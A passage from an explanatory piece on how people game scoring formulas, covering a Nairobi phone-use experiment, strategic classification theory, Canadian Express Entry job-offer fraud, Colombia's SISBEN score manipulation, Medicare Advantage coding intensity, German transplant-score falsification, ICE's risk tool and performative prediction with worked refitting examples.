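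The college's applicants paid the same for every point. The Kenyan model instead assumes that each further change is harder than the last, so that changing a behaviour by d costs ½ × c × d². People stop when the next text or call costs them more than it pays, which gives

change in behaviour = payment per action / c

The researchers had set the payment and could observe the change in behaviour, so they could solve for c. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a payment of one shilling per action should produce about 29 extra texts a week but only 2 extra calls. The estimate was 1.11 for receiving a call, because somebody else has to ring, and 1.93 for calls with people outside the phone's contact list. Behaviour that is hard to describe, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, had a far higher c.

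Some of these estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra shilling paid per text raised the number sent by 24.5, but the standard error was 16, so that result alone could be due to chance. The researchers could rule out chance only for the payments taken together. Participants also changed behaviour they weren't being paid for. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, probably to ask friends to ring. Most of these side effects were too noisy to measure, so the final model leaves them out.

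Some people also found it easier than others to change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9 per cent easier, and the most adept tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy as the least adept tenth. The app could not detect most of this difference.

### A formula that expects to be gamed

An ordinary formula chooses a constant a and a weight b for each feature x, so that a + bx comes as close as possible to the label y on the data from the control weeks. The robust formula does the same sum with the behaviour it expects to see once people know the rule. For one feature, each person's payment becomes

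a + b × (x + b/c) = a + bx + b²/c

The last term is what a person gains by gaming. If everybody has the same c, everybody gains the same amount, and subtracting it from the constant a corrects for the gaming without losing accuracy. This is equivalent to raising the college's threshold from 60 to 65. If c varies between people, so does the gain, and the formula can't distinguish a skilled gamer from a person with a higher income. The damage grows with the square of the weight and shrinks as c rises, so the robust formula puts less weight on things that are easy to change.

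The two formulas for income came out like this, in shillings:

standard: 301 + 0.63 per call made − 0.40 per text sent + 0.07 per text received

robust: 305 + 0.54 per call made − 0.11 per text sent − 0.12 per evening text

The robust formula kept most of the weight on calls, which are hard to change, but cut the penalty for sending texts by almost three-quarters. It replaced texts received with texts sent or received in the evening, which are harder to change.

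In the last eight weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned people to the standard or the robust formula. Some participants learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn for any number of calls and texts.

The table shows how much payments typically differed from the right amount, in US dollars, across eight characteristics including income, reasoning ability and marital status. The measure is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

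| | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust formula | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard formula 23 per cent less accurate. An institution that switched to the robust formula when it disclosed would lose only 9.3 per cent (about 8 per cent in the 2020 version). When the formulas were disclosed, the robust one was 11 per cent more accurate than the standard one, a statistically significant difference. It also paid out less, an average of $3.54 a week against $3.96. When the formulas were secret, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

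The income challenge shows that a formula may have little accuracy to lose. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in income between participants, so even the secret formula was barely better than paying everybody the average. By the model's estimate, the typical person could earn only about 4.5 shillings by sending fewer texts. When the formulas were disclosed, the robust one missed by $3.48 and the standard one by $3.68, a gap that could easily be chance. The robust formula's benefit shows up only when all the characteristics are pooled.

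The pooled result probably overstates the robust method's advantage somewhat. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they preferred characteristics for which the two formulas differed noticeably, and that these may be easier to game than a random selection. They also found mistakes in their calculation of the early robust formulas, though the corrected ones were very similar. Some participants had earlier been paid to change the same behaviour that a formula later used, which might have made the cost estimates look more accurate than they were. Leaving these people out hardly changes the comparison, with errors of $4.68 for the standard formula and $4.11 for the robust one.

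Few agencies could run a 19-week experiment to learn how hard it is for people to change the features a formula uses. The researchers therefore asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses were only loosely correlated with the experiment's measurements (0.30). Even so, the researchers' model predicts that an income formula built on the guesses would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement from using the measurements. For a formula predicting reasoning ability, both the guesses and the measurements offered almost no improvement. A rough idea of which features are easy to change may be enough to keep a formula from relying on them.

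### When the change is real

Sending fewer texts did not raise anyone's income in Nairobi, so every response to the formula was gaming. In other settings, people's efforts to change their score can also change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, a good predictor of success at school. Parents could respond by buying books and leaving them unread, but if they read them with their children, the pupils might do better.

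*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) analyses a teacher who sees only test scores and wants students to study instead of cheating. Students divide their effort according to how much each activity adds to the score. If cheating adds more for the same effort, no weight on the test will make them study, and the teacher needs another feature, such as homework, that rewards studying more. The paper shows that if any reasonable rule can get students to study, a weighted sum of features can too.

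To choose weights that encourage improvement, the institution has to know which features cause the outcome and which are only correlated with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that designing such a scoring rule is as hard as working out cause and effect from data.

Shrivastava and colleagues study the case where people who change their features become as qualified as those who already had them. An applicant who moves from 57 to 60 then has the same chance of finishing the course as people who started on 60. For a single feature, they prove that the best threshold is at least as high as it would be if nobody changed, and no higher than it would be if every change were gaming. The college should therefore set its threshold no lower than 60 and no higher than 65. If it assumes that everyone is gaming, it may turn away people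 whose effort would have made them good students.

The result depends on the assumption that the original relation between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for skills and qualifications, but less reasonable for features that only signal something. An agency that made this assumption for a proxy means test would not consider it an error to pay a family that had sold its television to qualify.

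### People who have to guess the rule

All these models assume that people know the rule and work out their best response, but the Kenyan participants often did neither. When the app kept the formula secret, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula penalised. In the income challenge, participants who had not seen the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded, although these small changes could have been due to chance. Participants who saw the formula changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded in 75 per cent of cases.

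Keeping the formula secret therefore protected the predictions fairly well, but the data still changed, because people who wanted to look rich used their phones the way they thought a rich person would. Their guesses differed, so most of these changes had little effect on accuracy. The test also lasted only a few weeks, far less time than the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards had.

People can also misjudge a rule they have seen. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misperceive how much weight a formula gives to each feature, and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. They found such biases in experiments with human participants. These misjudgements can leave the institution better or worse off than if everyone had calculated correctly.

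*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) analyses what goes wrong when an institution guards against gaming by assuming that people are perfectly rational. It uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and risks. People who dread losses may not change their circumstances even when it would be worth it, so the institution defends against gaming that never happens. Others overrate a small chance of success, or fear rejection so much that they change more than they need to, and end up past the threshold the institution raised to prevent gaming.

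The college example shows how many wrong decisions the first of these mistakes can cause. Suppose that only two applicants in ten try to raise their scores, that they all pay 2 a point, and that there are again ten people at each score. If the threshold stays at 60, the college wrongly admits 10 people. If it raises the threshold to 65, it wrongly rejects the 40 qualified people between 60 and 64 who did nothing, which is four times as many mistakes. Raising the threshold reduces mistakes only if more than half of the applicants try to raise their scores.

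The Kenyan model also overestimated gaming. It predicted that disclosure would push the standard formula's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. In the control weeks, when nobody had a reason to change anything, the robust formula missed by $3.74 and the standard one by $3.66, so excessive caution would have reduced the institution's accuracy by only about 2 per cent. The loss was small because the robust formula used different weights rather than simply setting a higher bar for everyone.

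People may also adapt to the kind of assessor. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, PNAS, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that an AI system would assess them, instead of a human, presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI gives analytical traits the most weight, which participants held whether or not it was true of the system.

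If a company trains a hiring model on answers candidates gave to human interviewers, then tells new candidates that an AI will assess them, the new answers will differ from the training data in a predictable direction. Candidates who hold the belief about AI most strongly will shift the furthest. If everyone shifted equally, changing a constant in the model would correct for it, as in the Kenyan formula when everybody has the same c. If some candidates shift more than others, the model will score a belief about AI as if it were a trait. The study measured how people present themselves, not whether a model would then choose worse staff.

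### Job offers in Canada's Express Entry

Canada chooses many of its skilled immigrants through Express Entry, which ranks candidates on a scale of up to 1,200 points for age, education, language, work experience and other traits. In regular draws, the government invites the highest-ranked candidates to apply for permanent residence. Officials set the points by rule instead of fitting them to new data, and candidates can look up exactly how many points each trait earns.

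When Canada's Express Entry system opened in January 2015, a qualifying job offer was worth 600 points, enough to all but guarantee an invitation to apply for permanent residence. In November 2016 the government cut this to 200 points for senior managers and 50 for most other skilled jobs. Even 50 points mattered, because in the general draws of early 2024 the lowest successful scores were between about 520 and 550, and many candidates were only a few points short. A single candidate aged 29 gets 49 more points for age than one aged 38, and the older candidate could make up that difference by buying a job offer.

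An offer usually counted only if the employer had a Labour Market Impact Assessment, a document in which the government states that hiring a foreigner will not harm Canadian workers. The employer pays 1,000 Canadian dollars for it and may not pass the cost on to the worker. But Canadian journalists found brokers and employers who sold these documents to would-be immigrants for tens of thousands of dollars, sometimes for jobs that did not exist.

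In the theory's terms, the benefit was permanent residence and the cost of changing one's circumstances was a market price. Everyone faced the same price, but some candidates found it much harder to pay, so the trade favoured those with savings or relatives who could lend to them. It also harmed other candidates, because each draw has a limited number of places. If 100 people buy their way into a draw of 1,000, 100 others lose their places and the lowest successful score rises automatically, without the government raising the threshold.

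In December 2024 the immigration minister, Marc Miller, announced that job offers would no longer earn points, and the change took effect on 25 March 2025. The department said it wanted to reduce fraud and remove the incentive to buy an assessment. The change applied to everyone still waiting in the pool, but not to candidates who had already received an invitation or applied. A job offer can still help a candidate qualify for some Express Entry programmes.

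The Canadian government reduced the weight on job offers to zero because people could buy false ones. The Kenyan formula would do the same only if job offers provided no useful information when people could buy them at that price. A genuine offer shows that a Canadian employer wants the candidate, but candidates with genuine offers lost their 50 points along with those who had bought false ones. Whether the ranking now picks better immigrants depends on how many of the offers were false, and the government did not publish a figure when it announced the change. Each offer also needed an employer willing to sign it, so candidates could not have produced one alone.

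## Officials, clinicians and insurers who alter the record

A Canadian employer who had sold one false job offer knew what the immigration department would accept, and could sell the next with less effort. Other intermediaries can also reuse what they learn. Suppose working out a secret welfare formula costs 500 and qualifying is worth 50 to a family. No family will do it for its own form alone. But a town official who enters the answers of 1,000 families, and gains 5 in votes, favours or fees from each one that qualifies, could gain up to 5,000 for the same 500. The official also records each family's possessions, so can leave out a television that the family would otherwise have to hide.

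Intermediaries can therefore distort far more data than households acting separately, and they can do it for people who never asked them to. They also choose whom to help. If a mayor lowers supporters' scores, the errors follow political connections, which no questionnaire records. Some intermediaries don't act for gain. The assessors suspected of raising homeless clients' VI-SPDAT scores wanted to get those clients housed. But an intermediary who repeats the same trick leaves a pattern in the data, and such a pattern exposed the best-documented case.

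### Colombia's SISBEN scores

In the early 1990s Colombia set up a proxy means test called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection". A formula turned each family's answers about schooling, work, housing and utilities into a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. City families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

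Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed records of about 18 million people in poorer urban neighbourhoods whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the first years, many people believed that an interview alone would get them benefits, so mayors could offer interviews as favours. The number of interviews rose sharply around local elections, most of all before the one in 1997. This timing was strategic but did not require anyone to falsify anything.

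Some time after July 1997 the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Officials could then easily see which answers to change. In the weights that Camacho and Conover print in an appendix, a toilet connected to a sewer adds 6.83 points and a latrine adds 2.45. If an official recorded a latrine instead of a sewer connection, a family with 50 points would drop to 45.6 and qualify.

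From 1994 to 1997, the share of people at each score changed smoothly around the line at 47. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared there, with many people just under the line and far fewer just over it. Before 1998, the estimated drop was less than 0.1 percentage points of a year's interviews, which could be chance. It was 0.9 points in 1998 and 1.7 points in 2001.

Officials seem mostly to have changed the recorded answers, from which the software then calculated the scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, they nearly always got the recorded score, and the distribution of recalculated scores had the same sudden drop. In one municipality, the records list about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods as interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31. They had identical schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry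 clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people were in groups with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had altered scores, in a country of 40 million. That is a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data, and they put the cost at about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 415,000 people with near-identical answers make up only about a seventh of the three million, so nobody has identified who changed most of the scores.

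### Elections and other explanations

To explain the switch from well-timed interviews to false answers, Camacho and Conover model a mayor who weighs votes against the risk of exposure. In simplified form, their result is

share of ineligible people given a lower score = (value of the extra votes × share of people above the line) / cost of cheating

As in the Kenyan formula, the amount of cheating equals the gain from it divided by its difficulty. The pamphlet made cheating easier because officials no longer had to guess which answers mattered. The model also predicts more cheating where elections are competitive, since votes are worth more in a close race.

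They tested this on the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003, using the margin at the previous election to indicate how close a race the mayor expected. Where that margin had been about 18 percentage points narrower, the cliff was larger by 0.18 of a standard deviation, a modest effect. This relationship appeared in the six months before an election, but not in the six months before those or in the same months a year earlier. The main result uses 132 observations and the two checks about 470 each, so they cover different sets of elections, which may explain some of the contrast. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, so they would have been cheating for their party or for a later campaign of their own.

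Several innocent explanations could account for a cliff, and Camacho and Conover tested them in turn:

- *The formula.* Some scores might simply be easier to reach than others. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break at 47.
- *The recession of 1999.* Poverty may have risen, but when they applied the formula to national surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain by lying, the scores passed smoothly through 47.
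- *Better targeting.* Officials might have become better at finding poor areas. Yet the mix of richer and poorer neighbourhoods they visited stayed roughly constant, and the municipalities that interviewed later were not significantly poorer.

Families who lied and enumerators who pitied them could also have pushed scores down. Camacho and Conover argue that this would have lowered scores across the whole distribution without producing a sudden break at exactly 47 in the year after officials got the formula. The argument is weaker if officials passed the formula on to families, and the study does not rule out that some families cheated on their own.

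The altered answers changed who got insurance but not the formula's weights, which officials had set beforehand. Some of the three million may have been poor people whom honest answers would have disqualified, and Camacho and Conover concede that lowering those scores could have done good. But they add that the money was probably wasted if political connections determined whose scores fell.

Colombia replaced the questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. A later study found that people were manipulating the second version. The fourth version predicts how much a household can earn, and the government checks the household's answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group.

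### Extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Unlike the Colombian officials, who broke the rules to change scores, American health insurers can legally raise a score by recording every illness they can find. Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, lets members choose between traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, and Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a monthly sum for each person it covers. In 2025 about 35 million people, 55 per cent of those eligible, chose a private plan.

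The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for members it expects to cost more. A model gives each member a risk score based on traits such as age and sex and on the diagnoses in their file, with 1.0 as the national average. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report from the independent commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. His age and sex alone brought the insurer $6,726 a year. A diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes raised that to $8,010, and adding vascular disease raised it to $11,630.

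The Medicare Advantage weights come from a regression of a year's spending on diagnoses and personal traits (Johnson 2026, *Considerations for implementing Medicare Advantage encounter data in risk adjustment*). The government fits the regression only on people in traditional Medicare, so when a Medicare Advantage insurer adds a diagnosis to a member's file, its payment rises but the weights stay the same. As in Colombia, gaming therefore distorts the data the government scores, not the data it uses to fit the model.

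The data used to fit the payment model are also flawed, because doctors in traditional Medicare earn the same whether or not they record every chronic illness, and so they leave some out. This leads to overpayment even if insurers are honest. Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare cost $10,000 a year each, and 20 of them have vascular disease, which adds $4,000. Their doctors record it for only 10. The other 90 cost $10,444 on average, because 10 of them have the disease without a diagnosis on file. The model therefore sets payment at $10,444 per member, plus $3,556 for each recorded case. An insurer that has 100 identical members and correctly records all 20 cases receives $1,115,556 for people who cost $1,080,000, an overpayment of about 3.3 per cent.

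MedPAC calls insurers' tendency to record more diagnoses for the same people "coding intensity." The term covers thorough records, mistakes and fraud, and MedPAC says the data are often not enough to tell them apart. Some insurers pay doctors for each diagnosis they confirm. Others send staff to members' homes to ask about their health, or have staff search old medical charts for illnesses missing from the bills. Diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023, and chart reviews and health assessments together accounted for about half of all coding intensity.

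Two studies that MedPAC cites suggest that much of the extra illness in members' records is not real. One followed people whose family doctor joined a corporate practice. Their risk scores rose 25 per cent within two years and 35 per cent within five, but they used no more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. The other checked medical records and laboratory tests and found that diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet in insurers' submissions, obesity appeared 96 per cent more often and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often.

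### What the extra coding costs

MedPAC estimates that the government will spend 14 per cent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Most of the difference does not come from altered records.

| Source of the difference, 2026 | Share of traditional Medicare spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules unrelated to risk scores | −1% | −$3 billion |
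| Favourable selection | +11% | +$57 billion |
| Coding, after the legal reduction | +4% | +$22 billion |
| Total | +14% | +$76 billion |

Favourable selection means that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their scores predict, even if every diagnosis is correct. The coding figure includes a cut that Congress requires. MedPAC projects that private-plan members' scores will be about 10 per cent higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. The government then reduces every score by 5.9 per cent, which leaves them about 4 per cent higher (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035, before MedPAC's rounding).

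A flat cut has the same weakness as the college's higher threshold, since it works only if everyone games to the same degree. In 2024 about half of the insurers, with 16 per cent of members, coded so little that the cut cost them money. Eight others coded more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* proposes ranking insurers' contracts by coding intensity to decide which to audit first. The cut also loses its effect as insurers adapt. The overpayment remaining after the cut rose from 3 per cent in 2018 to 10 per cent in 2022, although the cut stayed at 5.9 per cent.

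The government then phased in a new version of the model, V28, between 2024 and 2026. It drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers found easy to add. It also gives three kinds of diabetes the same weight, because insurers had been reporting complications far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did. Under the contracts with the most intensive coding, insurers reported acute complications about twice as often as those doctors did for similar patients. An insurer now gains nothing by recording a milder case as a more serious one, but it also gets no extra money for a member whose diabetes really is more serious. Canada made a similar trade-off when it stopped giving points for job offers.

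Using the same 2024 data for both versions, MedPAC found that scores were about 18 per cent too high under the old model and 9 per cent too high under V28, and that the insurers that had coded the most lost the most. The result for 2026 is a projection, and MedPAC (2026) warns that insurers may still adapt. Correa and Patil think they will, and report in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that companies already sell training and AI tools for raising scores under V28. Insurers could also move to methods that the rules still allow. According to Brookings (2026), if the government stopped counting diagnoses from chart reviews and health assessments, plans would probably collect them in other ways, partly by wasting doctors' time.

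### The insurers' objections

Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, says that MedPAC exaggerates the excess. Its memo, Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, notes that officials at the government's Medicare agency put the excess at 1.5 to 2 per cent, while MedPAC had said 10. But the officials used 2022 data to calculate what the excess would have been under V28, whereas MedPAC's 10 per cent was for the old model that the government actually used that year. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, add that the officials assumed insurers would not change their behaviour, so their estimate probably overstates what V28 achieves. MedPAC's 4 per cent for 2026 includes several more years of growth in coding. Both estimates use MedPAC's method.

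That method is the more serious point of dispute. MedPAC assumes that groups matched on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution are equally ill, and attributes any remaining gap in scores to coding. If private plans attract sicker people within those groups, some of the gap is real illness. A study supported by the insurers' association AHIP argued this after comparing 10,287 members with similar people in traditional Medicare. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) replies that the sample included only people who joined at 65 after three years of continuous insurance, and who are unlike most members. One of its two writers is a former vice chair of MedPAC, and both had worked on an earlier study that the industry criticised. The laboratory results weaken the insurers' case on obesity and kidney disease but partly support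 it on diabetes. MedPAC also tried adding other traits to its comparison, which made little difference.

AHIP also argues, in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025), that CMS rejected MedPAC's figures when it chose not to cut scores by more than the legal minimum of 5.9 per cent. But CMS has never gone beyond the legal minimum since one took effect in 2014, so its choice is weak evidence about how large the problem is.

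Insurers have a stronger case when they say that the figures are estimates. In 2025 MedPAC projected that scores that year would be 16.4 per cent too high. A year later it lowered that estimate to 12.5 per cent, partly because it had real data on V28 and partly because it assumed slower growth in coding. The 4 per cent estimate for 2026 could change by a similar amount. Insurers also stress that the extra money pays for dental care and lower charges. MedPAC accepts this, but it doesn't affect whether the scores are accurate.

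### Priority for transplants

Doctors can alter records for patients they know and want to save. From December 2006 Germany allocated donor livers mainly by the MELD score, a formula that predicts how likely a patient is to die within three months. It uses three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine indicates how poorly the kidneys are working. Dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, so the rules set it at 4 for any patient on regular dialysis. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 scores about 15. A doctor who falsely reports dialysis raises that score to 28. In the American data that supported the formula, about 6 per cent of patients scoring 10 to 19 died within three months, compared with about 20 per cent of those scoring 20 to 29.

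After suspicions arose at Göttingen in 2012, auditors checked the German liver programmes' files for 2010 and 2011. They found serious breaches at four hospitals, including in about three-quarters of the roughly 100 cases they examined at Göttingen. At Leipzig, doctors had reported dialysis for dozens of patients who hadn't had it. Doctors may have moved their own patients ahead of sicker people, but the count of breaches may overstate the harm. Some involved giving livers to patients with alcoholic liver disease who hadn't gone six months without drinking, which breaks a rule but doesn't falsify a score. The audits show that data were false, but not how many people died because a liver went to someone else. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015, and Germany's highest criminal court upheld the acquittal in 2017.

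Gaming is harder to identify when patients really receive the treatment that raises their priority. In October 2018 the United States replaced its three priority levels for donor hearts with six. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery that helps the heart, generally went into the second level, and patients on high doses of heart drugs into the third. The share of heart recipients with a balloon pump then rose from under a tenth to more than a quarter. Heart disease cannot have changed that quickly. Doctors may have chosen the pump for the priority it brought. They may also have chosen it because the old top level had mixed critically ill patients with more stable ones, and a critically ill patient could now expect a heart within days instead of needing a long-term implanted device. Either explanation would account for the rise, and the patients' files are accurate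 in both cases. Only measurements taken before the pump was inserted could show which patients needed one.

### ICE's detention tool

The organisation that runs a tool can also distort it without altering anyone's data. When ICE officers arrest someone, they use the Risk Classification Assessment, software that rates how dangerous the person is and how likely they are to abscond, based on facts such as criminal record and family ties. The software originally recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed it the year before so that it no longer recommended release for anyone.

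According to government data from a lawsuit over ICE's New York office, the office released about 47 per cent of the people it rated as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 per cent from then until September 2019. These figures don't isolate the effect of the software, because the Trump administration was also telling officers to detain more people. The ratings could have been as accurate as before, and an auditor who checked every answer against the evidence might have found nothing wrong. But the recommendation no longer reflected risk, because even a person with a clean record and a family nearby could not get a better one than "refer to a supervisor".

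The change also reduced what ICE could learn, because it can find out whether a low-risk person would have come to a hearing only if it releases them. The New York office used to observe the outcome for 47 of every 100 people rated low-risk, but after the change it observed the outcome for 3.

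## What happens when models are refitted on distorted data

If ICE refitted its tool to the New York office's records, the data would include hardly any low-risk people who had been released. Any institution that refits a model on its own records faces some version of this problem, because the model has already affected what people do and what officials write down. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of this feedback loop in *Performative Prediction*.

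### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues drop the textbook assumption that the data stay the same whichever model the analyst chooses. They write θ for a model's weights and D(θ) for the features and labels that the institution would observe after using the model. To refit, the institution uses model θ, collects D(θ), and picks the weights that give the smallest average loss on those data, where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. When the institution uses the new weights, the data change again.

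The process may come to rest. If a model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, refitting returns the same weights, and Perdomo and colleagues call the model performatively stable. Whether refitting reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the weights of two models are one unit apart, the data they produce are at most ε apart. (The theory measures this with the "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other.)
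- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its least curvature. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from the best ones, so the data pin the weights down firmly.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, the most that its slope can change when the data or the weights move by one unit.

Refitting always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Refitting is guaranteed to settle on a stable model if people respond to a change in the model weakly enough, compared with how firmly the data determine the weights. Suppose two models are one unit apart. Their data are at most ε apart, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βε. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the two refitted models are at most βε/γ apart. If that figure is 0.5, every refit at least halves the distance to the stable model, and seven refits shrink it to less than a hundredth of its original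 size. If it is 1 or more, refitting is no longer guaranteed to settle, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does.

They also simulated a lender using a public data set of 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could change three of ten features, including how many credit lines they had open, but their true risk of default stayed the same. Refitting settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change and failed to settle when they were easy to change. The condition for settling is stricter than necessary. In a variant that adjusts the weights a little at a time, no setting met the corresponding requirement, but those with small ε still converged. The simulation also made the lender's task easier by having every applicant shift by the same amount, whereas in Nairobi the damage came from differences between people.

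Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, while strategic classification works out the response from people's costs and benefits. This makes performative prediction more general, but it also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That assumption failed in Colombia, where the jump at 47 points appeared only after officials had learned the formula's weights.

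### Gaming and refitting, worked through

This invented example has a single feature. An agency wants to predict an outcome x, measured so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It collects one figure that equals x exactly as long as nobody has a reason to change it. The prediction is that figure multiplied by a weight w, which starts at 1. Once the figure matters, people report

x + m × w × h

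Here h is a person's gaming ability relative to the average, with variance 1 and no relation to x, and m is how strongly people in general respond. As in the Kenyan formula, people game more when the weight is larger. The example leaves out gaming that everybody does equally, because it would only change the formula's constant.

When the agency refits, the best weight is the covariance between report and outcome divided by the variance of the report. The covariance is still 1, because gaming has nothing to do with x. The variance is 1 from x plus m²w² from gaming. Therefore

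new weight = 1 / (1 + m²w²)

Suppose m = 1. Under the first model people report x + h, which has variance 2, so the new weight is 0.5. With a weight of 0.5 people game half as much, the variance falls to 1.25, and the next weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8. People game more under that higher weight, so the following weight is lower again.

| Weight in use | Share of variance explained once people respond | New weight from refitting |
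|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 69% | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 55% | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 71% | 0.73 |
| 0.73 | 64% | 0.65 |
| 0.68 (settled) | 68% | 0.68 |

The middle column comes from the prediction error, x − w(x + mwh), whose average square is (1 − w)² + m²w⁴. The share explained is 1 minus that figure, and 0 per cent means the model does no better than predicting the average for everybody. The weight settles where w = 1/(1 + w²), at about 0.68, and the model then explains 68 per cent of the variance, down from 100 per cent before anyone gamed it.

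In this example the new weight also equals the share of variance that the refitted model explains in the agency's latest data. In the second round, the model would explain 80 per cent of the variance in the agency's tests, but only 55 per cent once people respond to the higher weight. A test on past records therefore overstates how well a refitted model will work whenever refitting raises the weight on something people can change.

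If people respond three times as strongly (m = 3), the weights run 1, 0.10, 0.92, 0.12, 0.89 and eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is low, hardly anyone games the figure, so the records are largely undistorted and refitting gives a model that explains 87 per cent of the variance in them. Once the agency adopts that model and people respond, its average squared error is more than five times the error from giving everybody the average. The next refit cuts the weight to 0.13, which explains only 24 per cent of the variance. A stable weight exists at about 0.40, but refitting moves away from it.

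The change comes at m = 2. The two alternating weights always add up to 1 and multiply to 1/m². Two different numbers that add up to 1 have a product below 1/4, so the weights can alternate only if m is greater than 2.

An agency can reduce the swings by moving only part of the way to the new weight. If it averages the old weight and the refitted one each time, the weights with m = 3 are 1, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40, and then stay at 0.40. But *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) points out that agencies refitting a proxy means test normally estimate the weights from the new survey alone, although a Bayesian method could combine it with earlier rounds.

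### Why the stable model may not be the best

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might fit its own data better. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the smallest loss on its own data performatively optimal. With m = 1, the optimal weight in the example is about 0.59. It explains 71 per cent of the variance, compared with 68 per cent for the stable weight, because people have less reason to game a smaller weight.

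Routine refitting would destroy this advantage. In records produced under the 0.59 model, a weight of 0.74 fits best and appears to raise the share explained from 71 to 74 per cent. Once the agency adopts that weight and people respond, the share falls to 63 per cent. To keep the better model, the agency would have to reject a change that looks like an improvement in its own tests. When m = 3, the best weight is one-third. It explains 44 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the stable weight and far less for either of the alternating weights.

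The college's higher threshold of 65, up from 60, and the robust formula in Nairobi were both attempts to reach this kind of optimum, since both allowed in advance for how people would respond. This requires knowing m, or something like it, whereas refitting alone requires only new data. The choice matters less when people respond weakly (when ε is small), because Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal weights are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

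Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) analyses an authority that announces a rule, knowing that people will then decide whether to comply with some standard. It finds that the most accurate rule can be one that rewards people with low scores, because such a rule discourages compliance, and a population in which almost nobody complies is easy to classify correctly. If people can also cheat by imitating compliance, the best rule may reward only a middle band of scores, or everyone outside it. Some other goals, such as requiring a minimum share of the rewarded people to be genuine compliers, rule out the perverse incentive, but refitting that checks only accuracy does not.

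### False labels

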